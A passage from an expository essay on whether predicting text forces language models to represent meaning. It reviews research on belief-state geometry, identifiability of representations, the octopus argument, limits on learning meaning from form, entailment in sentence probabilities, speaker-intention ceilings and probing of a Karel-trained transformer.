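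By comparison, a habit of wording that saves 0.1 bits on one token in ten lowers the average by 0.01 bits, more than ten times as much. Training adjusts a model in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so we expect the model to learn such habits first and the sizes of trophies much later, if at all. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), a blog post about why loss falls so regularly as models grow, proposes that natural data contains ever rarer features, distributed according to a power law, and that larger models capture more of them. If so, understanding probably doesn't begin at any particular loss. Models would learn common distinctions in meaning early and rare ones late, along with facts and phrases that lower the loss by similar amounts.

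We also can't tell from the saving how the model achieved it. "The A does not fit in the B because the A is too large" is true of most pairs of nouns, so a model could learn it as a template. "The lid does not fit over the jar because the lid is too small" needs a different template, as do sentences with "slide under", "squeeze through" and "wrap around". At some point, representing how large things are and what happens when one goes inside another takes less space than listing the templates. The compression argument is most plausible here, but it works only if the model doesn't have room to store all the templates.

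### The lookup table and the limit on size

The argument fails if the model can be any size. In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up a stored reply to the conversation so far. A table could predict text the same way, by listing every string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 with the correct probabilities for the next token beside each one. For contexts of that length, no model could predict better. The table understands nothing, because looking up one row doesn't involve its relation to any other row. Whoever filled in the table may have understood a great deal, but the hypothesis is about the predictor.

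The table needs 50,000²⁰ rows, or about 10⁹⁴, to cover strings of 20 tokens, which is only a sentence or so of text. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish and could be left out, but even if only ten tokens were plausible at each step, 10²⁰ rows would remain, which is over ten billion times the number of parameters in the small Llama 3.

A model of realistic size cannot store a separate prediction for every string, so it must treat many different strings alike. "Nadia dropped the glass and it broke" and "The glass broke when Nadia dropped it" have similar continuations, so a model could use the same prediction for both with little loss of accuracy. Grouping strings this way could lead the model to represent meaning, since sentences that mean the same thing tend to have similar continuations.

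But a limit on size also works against the hypothesis. A model without room for every useful distinction has to drop some, and its loss rises least if it drops those that reduce loss the least for the space they take up. These may include knowledge that reduces loss by 0.0009 bits per token. To show that a size limit forces a model to represent some piece of meaning, we would need to know how much that piece reduces loss and how much space it takes up, and neither number is part of the compression argument.

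### Belief states

Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of work on the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, gives an exact form to the idea of merging strings that have the same future. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models. The paper illustrates the theory with a source that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and then starts over. The source is a hidden Markov model, which moves among states nobody can see and emits a symbol with each move. It has three hidden states, one for each step in the cycle.

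An observer who starts reading in the middle doesn't know which state the source is in. The best the observer can do is assign a probability to each state, and this set of probabilities is the belief state. At first each state has a probability of 1/3. Suppose that the first symbol is a 1. The source can't have been at its fixed 0. It would certainly have emitted a 1 if it was at the fixed 1, and would have done so half the time if it was at the random bit, so the first possibility is twice as likely as the second. The source has since moved on one step. The observer should now believe, with probability 2/3, that the random bit comes next and, with probability 1/3, that the fixed 0 does. In general, after a symbol x, the new belief η′ follows from the old belief η by

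η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

An observer who has seen "01" knows that the random bit comes next. One who has seen "10" thinks that the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next. Both should therefore give even odds on the next symbol. If it is a 0, the symbol after "010" has to be 0 and the symbol after "100" has to be 1. An observer who had stopped distinguishing "01" from "10" because they predict the same next symbol would then have to guess.

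A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and carries only a running summary forward. It is a theorem that, if the network predicts as well as possible, its summary must differ for any two pasts that lead to different probabilities for later text, no matter how far ahead that text is. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens in its window, so in principle it could work out a distinction only when it needs it. Shai and colleagues therefore treat the same claim about transformers as a hypothesis to test.

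In their main experiment, the source had three hidden states and three symbols. Its possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state. The researchers trained a small transformer on sequences from this source, then fitted a linear map from its 64 final activations to the correct belief state. The map's output reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and a map fitted on 20 percent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 percent. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone had not produced the fractal.

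A second source emitted two random bits and then a third that was 1 only if the first two differed. This source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next symbol, but the network still represented them differently. Distances between belief states accounted for 95 percent of the variation in distances between the network's representations, while distances between next-symbol predictions accounted for only 31 percent. Although the network was trained only to predict the next symbol, it had therefore also represented information about later ones. The researchers could recover all of this information only by combining the activations of every layer.

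The formula above updates a belief one symbol at a time, but a transformer processes the whole context in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) derived the form the calculation should take when done in parallel, and used the result to predict the network's attention patterns and intermediate geometry on the same family of three-state sources. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trained a transformer on two processes that influence each other. A linear probe recovered the beliefs about each process separately and almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.992. Keeping beliefs separate can save space, since for two processes with ten states each, a joint belief needs 100 probabilities and separate beliefs need only 20.

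Savings of this kind would be essential for natural language if, as Shai and colleagues expect, a full set of beliefs about its source needs more dimensions than a network has. A language model could then keep only a compressed version, and the theory doesn't yet specify what it would discard. The sources they tested had only three to five states and two or three symbols. They also didn't test whether the network used the beliefs they decoded, so their evidence meets only the first of the two conditions for representation.

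Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the second source perfectly but does not represent its belief states linearly. Perfect prediction therefore does not require a linear format, though training tends to produce one. The hand-built network may still contain the same information in another format.

### Which distinctions prediction forces

If the theory extends to language, a perfect predictor must represent a distinction in meaning only if the distinction changes the probability of some later text. Whether Nadia's glass is whole meets this condition, since people in stories rarely drink from broken glasses. Whether she dropped it with her left hand meets it only if later text sometimes depends on such details. What a speaker meant meets it if later text shows how the listener understood it. The predictor need not represent a difference that never affects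 any text, however important it is to people, which raises the question of what text leaves undecided about the world. For a model that is only nearly perfect, the effect must also be frequent or large enough that ignoring it would exceed the model's allowed margin of error.

To predict text accurately, a model must also make distinctions unrelated to meaning. A text that contains "colour" will probably use "favour" rather than "favor", so an ideal predictor must track spelling. It must also distinguish "Nadia dropped the glass and it broke" from its paraphrase if writers who prefer one wording differ slightly in the words they use next. An ideal predictor's categories are therefore finer than meaning in some places and coarser in others. This is some support for non-human semantics, although a network could represent both the author's spelling and a human-like concept of breakage.

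These categories also do not have to mirror whatever produced the text. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. Shai and colleagues expect a network to learn beliefs about the smallest of these models, which may not resemble the actual source. Human text comes from people living in a world, but a predictor might represent something simpler that produces the same words.

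*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) shows how categories can arise from patterns of word use alone. The analysis starts with a table of which words ever follow which contexts in the training text, with a row for each word and a column for each context. Suppose the words are "dog", "cat", "tulip" and "apple", and there are three contexts, two followed only by the animals and one only by the plants. Subtracting each column's average turns the entries into +½ where a word follows the context and −½ where it doesn't. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, breaks the resulting table into independent patterns in order of strength. Here there is only one, and it separates animals from plants. "Dog" and "cat" have identical rows, so nothing in the data would lead a model to distinguish them. Adding a context that only "dog" can follow,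 such as "The pet that barks is", creates a second, weaker pattern that mainly separates the two.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis argue that, under simplifying assumptions, training gives words and contexts the geometry of these patterns, starting with the strongest, even though the network never constructs the table. In their example, which used sentences such as "The organism that hunts in groups is ...", the first pattern separated plants from animals and the second separated mammals from other animals. Combining patterns picked out narrower groups, such as cats within mammals. Learning broad distinctions first agrees with the arithmetic about the trophy, since they affect more of the text.

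The assumptions are fairly strong. Training can set the representation of each context freely, without the limits of a real architecture, and the network has at least as many dimensions as there are words. The result is also compatible with more than one view. The categories resemble human ones, which supports the idea of human-like similarity structure, but they come entirely from which words follow which contexts. Zhao and Thrampoulidis add that not every pattern has a meaning people can interpret.

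### Whether equal predictions mean equal representations

All models that predict text perfectly might have to use the same representations. If so, finding that one of them represents meaning would show that they all do. Identifiability theory studies how far a model's behaviour determines its internal workings.

A language model's last step is simple. It has a vector f(x) for the context x, which is its final-layer representation, and a vector g(y) for each token y. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the probability of y is proportional to the exponential of the total:

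p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

Many pairs of context and token vectors have the same dot product. For the context vector f = (2, 1) and the token vector g = (3, 1), it is 7. Doubling the first entry of f and halving the first entry of g gives (4, 1) and (1.5, 1), whose dot product is also 7. So stretching, rotating or skewing all the context vectors doesn't affect any prediction, provided that one makes a compensating change to the token vectors.

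Roeder and colleagues (2021) proved that, under certain conditions, no other changes are possible. The conditions are that two models give every token the same probability in every context, that their vectors have the same number of dimensions, and that the vectors of at least one model span all of those dimensions. A single invertible matrix M then turns one model's final representations into the other's, f(x) = M f̃(x). *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) removed the last two conditions. Without them, the linear relation holds only for the parts of the vectors that affect the predictions, and the remaining parts can differ in any way.

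The paper's title refers to a further result about linear probes. A linear probe might recover, from a model's representation of any text, how the model would answer if the question "Is the text written in English?" came next. Under suitable conditions, such a probe exists either for every model with the same next-token probabilities or for none. This is the closest these results come to proving necessity, because if one perfect predictor had a meaningful property of this kind, all of them would.

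But the theorem doesn't show which properties the models share, or whether those properties concern meaning. Marconato and colleagues point out that their definitions also apply to random strings of letters and digits. And no real model meets the main condition exactly. The formula gives every token a nonzero probability, but some sequences never occur in human text, so a model of this form can't match the true distribution. Two trained models will at best have nearly the same probabilities.

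Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can make nearly the same predictions even when no linear map comes close to matching their final representations. They measured the difference in predictions by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode text with one model's probabilities when the other's are correct. Such pairs of models exist for any divergence above zero, however small.

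The construction can be pictured with arrows. In the first model, each token's arrow points in its own direction, and each context's arrow points closest to that of the token most likely to follow. The second model assigns the same arrows to different tokens and moves each context's arrow along with that of its most likely next token. Tokens that were neighbours in the first model may be far apart in the second. Lengthening all the token arrows makes both models more confident in the same choices, so their predictions become almost identical while their arrangements of contexts remain as different as before.

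The construction depends on near-certainty, and predictions of natural text are often far from certain. The corollary about models that come arbitrarily close to the best score likewise assumes that each input has only one correct answer. But the effect also occurs in practice, since Nielsen and colleagues found quite different representations in image classifiers that performed about equally well. They also defined a stricter distance between models, under which closeness does guarantee similar representations. This distance depends on relative probabilities even among very unlikely tokens, which barely affect the usual loss. For example, suppose one model gives "sang" one chance in a million after "Nadia dropped the glass and it", and another gives it one in a billion. The models differ by about 10 bits at that token, but the token is so rare there that the average loss hardly changes.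 In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer together by this measure and had more similar representations. The same might be true of larger language models, and measurements of convergence between real models provide evidence about whether it is.

The result rules out one way to prove the hypothesis. Models with nearly the same loss can differ internally, so a discovery about one does not automatically apply to the others. The result doesn't refute the hypothesis, because two models could arrange their representations differently and both represent meaning.

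All of these theorems are about the final layer. Two networks with identical final vectors could compute them in different ways, one by tracking the state of Nadia's glass and the other by some combination of templates. The earlier layers, which the theorems don't cover, may also contain most of what a network represents about the text. In the second experiment of Shai and colleagues, information about later symbols was spread over several layers and could not be recovered from the last one, because the last layer only has to produce the next prediction.

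### Whether a predictor must work as people do

One writer on an AI forum argued that predicting a process well doesn't require thinking the way the process works. A person can work out what a Python program will print without translating it into machine instructions, as a computer does. A language model trained on the logs of computer programs might reconstruct the programs or interpolate between logs it has seen. The writer thought that human-looking mistakes are weak evidence of human-like thinking, because two systems of similar ability tend to fail on the same hard cases whatever their methods. A commenter replied that models seem to do what people do when they make snap judgements, and proposed training a person and a transformer to predict the same unfamiliar sequence and comparing their errors. The writer doubted that errors could show whether a model thinks like a person unless researchers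 also examined the mechanisms.

The argument is convincing about methods. The transformer in *Constrained belief updates* is a small example of a system that reaches the standard answer by a different method, since it computes correct beliefs in parallel. A predictor also has a different task from a writer. Someone writing about Nadia knows what they want to say, while a predictor must assign probabilities to everything that many possible writers might say. Similarly, a result in computational mechanics is that predicting a sequence often takes a more complicated mechanism than generating it.

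However, the hypothesis is mainly about what a model represents, and a model can represent the same thing as a person while using a different method. A pocket calculator and a child both add numbers, but by different methods. Likewise, a model could use a calculation that never occurs in a brain and still represent that broken glasses hold no water. The forum argument would refute the hypothesis only if "much as people do" included how people reach their conclusions, and neither inferential role nor similarity structure requires that.

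Direct comparisons of people and language models confirm that a better predictor of text does not necessarily understand it better. For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) paid 60 people to guess the next token in passages from the web, revealing the answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the participants averaged 29 percent correct. GPT-3 got 56 percent, and a model with 125 million parameters, about 1,400 times smaller, beat every participant. Practice helped little, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses all scored between 26 and 32 percent. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, so unfamiliar word fragments may account for part of it.

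These figures ignore how confident the guesses were, so the researchers designed a second game to estimate people's loss. Because nobody can state a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, 54 people saw the true next token beside one generated by a small GPT-2 model and said how likely each was to be the real one. The estimated human loss was higher than GPT-2's. The estimate is rough, since it covers only 120 positions and some players found the scoring hard to understand. The method also heavily penalizes poorly calibrated probabilities, so people's implicit predictions may be better than the game suggests.

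GPT-2 wrote less coherently than people, even though it predicted text better. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a coherent writer needs only one good continuation, whereas a predictor must weigh all the plausible ones, using many details that don't affect coherence. This is a problem for Gwern's use of human performance as the mark of understanding, because a model could match people's total loss by being much better at some things and worse at others. If its memory for names lowers its loss by 2 bits on one token in a hundred, its average loss falls by 0.02 bits per token, more than twenty times the increase from failing every case like the trophy example.

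Such trade-offs are possible unless a model's loss is close to the best that its class of models can reach. Near that limit, the model can't lack anything whose absence would raise its loss by more than the remaining gap. The best achievable loss for natural text is unknown, so although a model's score can show that it predicts better than people, it can't show that the model is close enough to the limit for the compression argument to apply.

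## What text alone leaves undecided about meaning

A model can predict text perfectly while ignoring differences in meaning that never affect any text, so prediction can require it to represent only the parts of meaning that do affect text. Text contains less evidence of what words refer to than of their inferential role, and the amount of evidence about a speaker's intentions varies from a lot in some texts to none in others.

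### The octopus

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument that text leaves meaning undecided, which Gomes and Shyam (2024) retell in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*. Two people stranded on different desert islands talk to each other through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus that knows nothing about the surface taps the cable and learns to predict their replies more and more accurately. Bender and Koller claim that however well the octopus predicts, it will never grasp what the words mean, because it has never been in the world they are about.

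*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intentions they serve. Their conclusion follows quickly from that definition, because the cable doesn't carry the islanders' intentions or the islands themselves. But the story leaves open what the octopus has to work out to predict so well. If one islander reports that the glass broke, the octopus should stop expecting anyone to drink from it. It might learn that whatever people call a "glass" no longer holds whatever they call "water" once it has "broken", without knowing what any of these things are. The octopus would then have learned much of the inferential role of "glass" but not its reference.

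Gomes and Shyam reply that knowledge doesn't require direct contact with what it is about. They adopt the philosopher Bird's view that existing knowledge is as good a basis for further knowledge as seeing or pointing. People have recorded centuries of observation in text, so on this view a system that learns from text can learn about the world. Most people know about Pluto this way, but they already know from experience what "cold" and "round" mean, while the octopus starts with no words it understands from experience.

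### Where reference could come from

Søgaard sorts the debate into five positions, according to what each grants a language model.

| Position | Inferential role | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes, because the model's map of concepts resembles the structure of the world |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, because the model belongs to a chain of language use |
| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots, through human feedback |

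Søgaard places Bender and Koller in the first position and Piantadosi and Hill in the second. He suspects that people who defend the first position really hold the second, since denying models any inferential semantics would mean claiming that they memorised all their inferences. But he admits that the boundary is hard to test. A model that has learned to tell verbs from nouns may look very much like one that has learned to tell processes from things.

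The fourth position includes Mandelkern and Linzen's argument about inherited reference. Søgaard objects that this account is too permissive. Two models might learn to complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because of "slams" and the other because of "Benny". Both have the same causal connection to the text, so the account gives no reason to say that the first understands it better. Even a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would qualify. The objection works better against an account of understanding than against an account of reference, because people can refer to someone even when they are badly mistaken about that person.

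Baggio and Murphy's rejoinder to Mandelkern and Linzen circulated in 2024 and appeared in *Computational Linguistics* in June 2026. According to Søgaard, who discusses the earlier version, they argue that external chains can't explain reference in general, although they seem to accept the explanation for some parts of speech. They end up taking the second position.

This dispute matters less to the hypothesis than it may seem to. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model's words refer because of the model's history, so two models with identical parameters could differ in what they refer to. Søgaard uses such a pair to argue against the fifth position. On that position, if chat training happened to leave a model's parameters unchanged, the chatbot would refer and the identical base model would not, and the same would be true of every copy of each. He finds this absurd. Whether or not he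 is right, the two models would make exactly the same predictions, so a model does not have to represent this kind of reference to reach a low loss.

### Dictionaries without translated examples

Søgaard's argument for the third position starts from programs that build bilingual dictionaries without any translated examples. Such a program takes two sets of word vectors, each learned from text in a single language, and tries to align them so that the distances between words match. If "glass" is near "cup" and far from "kettle", and "verre" is equally near "tasse" and equally far from "bouilloire", that is evidence that the three English words translate to the three French ones in that order. With thousands of words, very few ways of matching them fit well. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models learned only syntax or inferential role, so they must have learned something more.

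The first premise is doubtful. French and English speakers live in the same world, so their words should have similar inferential roles, which could be enough for the program to match them. The matching also only pairs words with other words. Søgaard partly allows for this by distinguishing weak reference from strong reference. Weak reference connects words to some other representation of the world, such as the vectors of an image model, while strong reference connects them to the world itself. He claims empirical support only for weak reference.

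Søgaard also answers an objection that goes back to Newman in 1928, that shared structure is too easy to find to establish reference. He points out that the way of measuring distance between vectors is fixed in advance, so a program can't produce a match simply by redefining closeness. That seems right, but it doesn't help where two different worlds have the same structure. In a mirror image of our world, where people use "left" for the side we call right, they would write that most people are right-handed and that the heart is on the left, just as we do. A program would pair their "left" with our "left", even though the words refer to opposite sides.

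### Programs with a hidden number

In a second example, Bender and Koller argued that someone who sees only the source code of programs, and never runs them, has no information about what the programs output. Critics replied that real code contains tests. A programmer who writes "x = 3" may add a line asserting that x equals 3. Programmers usually write assertions that pass, so a reader could learn from them what "x = 3" does. Ordinary sentences such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" may give similar clues.

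Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked whether such clues are enough. They gave an imaginary learner more help than any text would. The learner can choose two expressions and a context, and is told whether the expressions have the same value there. After finitely many questions, it must produce a representation of each expression. A second procedure, which can't ask questions, must then decide from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in any given context.

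A learner can represent which expressions have the same value if every expression keeps its value wherever it occurs, as "2 + 6" does in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value as the expression, then represents the expression by that string's position in the list. The search always ends, because the list includes the expression itself. Two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same value. Researchers have since trained models on such languages.

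Learning meaning from text alone can be impossible if the values of expressions depend on context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages in which each program contains a visible number n and a function that checks whether n is less than a constant M. Each language has its own M, which is not given to the learner, and in one language M is infinite. The learner has to determine when the function is equivalent to "True".

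Suppose that M is infinite and the learner tries n = 5, n = 100 and n = 1,000,000, getting the answer "equal" each time. Eventually it must stop asking and settle on its representations. But if M had been 1,000,001, the learner would have received the same answers and formed the same representations, which would be wrong for every n from 1,000,001 upward. However many questions the learner asks, some larger finite M would give the same answers, so no learner can get every language in the family right.

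The proof doesn't depend on what "value" means, so it would apply even if the learner's questions were about what speakers intended. But it allows no errors, which limits its bearing on prediction. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a known upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of a million. Without a limit, a learner that had checked numbers up to a million would make errors only on programs with larger numbers. If such programs are very rare, its average loss would be very close to the best possible. Merrill and colleagues don't claim to have proved anything about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder, because pronouns and words like "that" also change their value with context.

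### Entailment in the probabilities of sentences

Text determines more about inferential role if we assume that writers tend to avoid contradicting themselves or adding nothing new. After "I have two cats", it would be odd to write "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing, but "One is orange" is fine. The sentences that people put together therefore carry information about what follows from what.

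Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, turned this observation into theorems. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. Their simplest theorem assumes a speaker who either stops or says a sentence chosen at random from all those they believe. Under that assumption, x entails y exactly when the speaker, having said x, is as likely to say y as to repeat x.

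For example, suppose that a glass is equally likely to be whole, in two pieces or in three pieces, and that the only sentences are "It broke" and "It broke into three pieces". After the speaker says "It broke into three pieces", both sentences must be true, so the speaker is equally likely to say either next, and the longer sentence passes the test for entailing "It broke". After "It broke", the glass might be in two pieces, in which case the speaker can repeat "It broke" but can't say "It broke into three pieces". The probability of hearing "It broke" twice is 13/108, and the probability of hearing it followed by the longer sentence is 4/108. These probabilities differ, so "It broke" doesn't entail the longer sentence.

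Real speakers don't recite random truths. A more realistic speaker, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, prefers sentences that tell the listener something new and avoids costly ones, such as long ones:

p(text | beliefs) ∝ exp(α × information − cost)

Here α sets how much the speaker cares about being informative. If y follows from x, saying y after x gives no new information, so its probability relative to stopping depends only on its cost. The same is true of saying y after y. Merrill and colleagues therefore arrive at the test

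p(xy) / p(x, end) = p(yy) / p(y, end)

where "end" means that the text stops there. If the two sides are equal, x entails y. A later erratum added that the test may also give this result for rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other.

This result is consistent with the proof about hidden numbers because the entailment test uses the exact probability of every text, while the learner in that proof had only finitely many answers. Those probabilities are very hard to estimate by counting. Merrill and colleagues calculate that sentences of four words would require about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had, and sentences of ten words would require about 10¹⁷.

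A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but a low loss doesn't guarantee that it does this well for the sentences used in the test. The test relies on the probability that someone says the same sentence twice in a row. People rarely do this, so a model could get that probability badly wrong with almost no increase in its loss.

The theorem establishes that predictions carry information about entailment, but it leaves open how a network stores that information. The researchers tested the theorem on artificial speakers with three possible situations and seven utterances, using up to 10 million texts. With a trigram model, which predicts each utterance from just the two before it, they recovered entailment better than chance and better than they did with raw counts. A trigram model is little more than a table of short sequences, so entailment can evidently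 be present in a model's probabilities without the model representing it in any richer way.

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, using several collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The test distinguished entailed from non-entailed pairs better than chance, but mostly in the wrong direction. The theory predicts that people avoid saying what already follows from what they have said, yet the models gave entailed sentences higher probabilities than other sentences. The reversed test worked better in models that predicted text better, and in one model it improved sharply after about a billion tokens of training. Sentences with "and" and "or" were an exception, fitting the original theory.

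To find out why, the researchers searched books, news, reviews and other text for sentences that followed from the five before them. After they removed mistakes by hand, such sentences made up between 0.24 percent of the text in Wikipedia and 1.88 percent in a collection of news. They roughly calculated that speakers who avoided redundancy would produce at most one such sentence in about 22,000. Of the examples they inspected, 44 percent were repetitions and 36 percent summaries or conclusions. One restaurant reviewer complained of finding a lemon in a beer and added, "Not an orange- a lemon." People may repeat themselves in case the listener missed something, but that didn't explain the reversal. The researchers think it might come from the way people explain things, since a conclusion is easier to take in after the reasons for it.

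The researchers conclude that the models implicitly represent some aspects of meaning in order to predict text. The link with lower loss supports this. But a sentence that follows from another often uses the same words, so a model that simply gives repeated words higher probability would also give entailed sentences higher probability. The researchers' sentence-length baseline doesn't rule this out. A better comparison would use pairs with the same words in a different order, such as "The dog chased the cat" followed by "The cat chased the dog".

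### What one utterance reveals about a speaker's intention

*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) considers speaker meaning, the meaning M that a speaker in a context C intends when producing an utterance U. The context is everything other than the utterance, such as who is speaking, what they can see and what they said earlier. A listener who shares the context infers a meaning M̂, and communication succeeds if M̂ matches M. A language model converts U into a representation Z, and a decoder estimates M from Z alone.

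The uncertainty that remains about the meaning once one knows the utterance, in bits, is

H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the context, and the second is the uncertainty that the context removes. Suppose that when people say "Nadia dropped the glass and it broke", half of them mean "stay out of the kitchen" and half are apologizing. The words alone leave 1 bit of uncertainty. Anyone in the kitchen can tell which is meant, so the first term is 0 and the second is 1. Cheng and Cotterell assume the first term is generally small, because people usually understand one another.

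The representation Z is calculated from U, so it can't contain more information about M than U does. From this and a standard result called Fano's inequality, they derive a ceiling on the probability p that any decoder finds the right meaning among |M| possibilities:

p ≤ 1 − (H(M|U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(|M| − 1)

H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the decoder is right. Because p is on both sides of the formula, we solve for the largest p that satisfies it. With four possible meanings and 1 bit of uncertainty left, that value is about 0.81. As a check, H₂(0.81) is about 0.70, and 1 − (1 − 0.70)/1.58 is about 0.81.

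A decoder reaches this ceiling only if one meaning has probability 0.81 and the other three share the rest equally. If the utterance instead rules out two meanings and leaves the other two equally likely, the uncertainty is still 1 bit, but even an ideal decoder will be right only half the time.

Cheng and Cotterell first checked the bound on artificial languages. In the discrete ones, some utterances always had the same meaning, while others gave no information about their meaning without the context. Small networks trained on the utterances alone stayed below the bound in every language. They then tested six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, three trained only on text and three on both text and images. For each model, they tried the activations of every layer and kept the best result.

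One test used Mandarin television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, so a subtitle may read "have chewing gum?" to mean "do you have chewing gum?" The full set had 904,996 short utterances and 12 possible pronouns, and the pronoun was missing from 20.3 percent of the utterances. The researchers trained and tested the decoders on a random sample of 50,000. A simple baseline, which copied the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessed "I", was right 85 percent of the time, and none of the models did considerably better. The paper gives the ceiling as 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another.

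The gap between 0.85 and the ceiling may not be room for improvement. The researchers count 13 forms of utterance, one for each pronoun and one for a missing pronoun. If "I" is also the most common missing pronoun, nobody who sees only the form can beat the baseline. But the models saw the whole sentence, and its other words might help identify the person. If the ceiling was calculated from the 13 forms, as seems likely from its value, a model that used those other words well could exceed it without contradicting the theorem.

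The other test used 38,975 successful rounds of a game in which two people see the same three colour chips and one describes a target chip so that the other can pick it out. The decoder had to recover the target's position in a three-dimensional colour space from a description such as "Darkish red", without seeing the chips. With each dimension scaled from 0 to 1 and a tolerance of 0.2, the calculated ceiling was 0.70, and every model scored below it.

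That ceiling is less secure than the one for pronouns, because the proof for continuous meanings seems to have a gap. Cheng and Cotterell divide the space into cells around well-separated points and argue that an estimate within the tolerance must fall in the right cell, but this isn't true near a boundary. If the points are at 0, 2 and 4 on a line, the tolerance is 1 and the true meaning is 0.9, then an estimate of 1.2 is close enough but falls in the cell around 2, while 0.9 belongs to the cell around 0. If an utterance leaves the meaning equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, a decoder that always answers 1 is always within the tolerance, yet the formula gives a ceiling of about 0.77. The models' scores on colours are still informative, but 0.70 may not be a limit on what a decoder could do.

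### Whole documents

In these experiments the models received one utterance at a time, but a language model normally reads everything that comes before it. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as part of the context, so a model that reads it has some of what their decoder lacks. Let T be the earlier text and E the rest of the context. The information from context then divides into two parts:

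I(M;C|U) = I(M;T|U) + I(M;E|U,T)

For a model that has read the earlier text, the ceiling depends on H(M|U,T), the uncertainty about meaning that remains given both the utterance and that text. This is never greater than H(M|U) and is often much smaller. If a novel has just described a barefoot child in the kitchen doorway, a reader knows that the remark about the glass is a warning. Novelists have to describe such details because their readers can't see the scene. Subtitles are an especially hard case because television dialogue can rely on the picture. Cheng and Cotterell leave richer contexts to further work, so how far the ceiling rises for complete documents is still unmeasured.

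Some uncertainty will remain in most documents, but the theorem applies to anyone who has only the text. A person who reads one subtitle without seeing the programme can't reliably tell whose chewing gum it is either, so the ceiling doesn't show that models interpret text differently from human readers. The ceiling also applies only to the best single guess. A model could still represent the possible intentions as well as the text allows by assigning a probability of one half to a warning and one half to an apology.

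Whether knowing the speaker's intention improves prediction depends on the text that follows. If V is that later text, knowing the intention can reduce the total loss on V by at most I(M;V|U,T) bits on average. Suppose the next line is either "The child stepped back" or "Never mind, it was old", depending on what the speaker meant. A model that considers both intentions can assign probability to both lines. After reading one, it can infer what the remark meant and use that to predict the rest of the scene.

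## Small models trained on text whose meaning is known

Nobody can say exactly what an ordinary document means, or how low a model's loss on it could go. Researchers can often work out both if they invent the text themselves. They write the rules of a small world, use them to generate text, and train a network only on that text. They can then compare the network's activations with the true state of the world after every token, and change the training text to see what difference it makes. The belief-state experiments had the same advantage, but their symbols didn't refer to anything, whereas the text in the following experiments describes robots, board games and streets.

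### A robot on a grid

Karel is a simple language for teaching programming, whose commands steer a robot around a grid. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) describes a transformer with 350 million parameters trained on 500,000 random Karel programs. The programs used five commands, which make the robot move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker or pick one up. Each program was preceded by five pairs of grids, each pair showing the grid before and after the program ran. The training text never showed the grid between two commands.

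By the end of training, the model wrote a program that worked for all five pairs in 92.4 percent of new cases. For the first half of training, its accuracy stayed near 10 percent, and at one point it responded to every task with nine commands to pick up a marker. Its programs then became more varied, but only 25 percent of them worked. In the last quarter of training, accuracy rose above 90 percent, while the loss on the program text kept falling at the same rate. Different programs can have the same effect, so a model can write a working program without predicting the particular one in the test data.

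Jin and Rinard then trained probes to predict three properties from the model's activations after each command it wrote: the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether it faced an obstacle. The combined score was 63 percent for a linear probe and 82 percent for the most powerful one. In the second half of the model's training, the scores rose almost in step with the share of its programs that worked.

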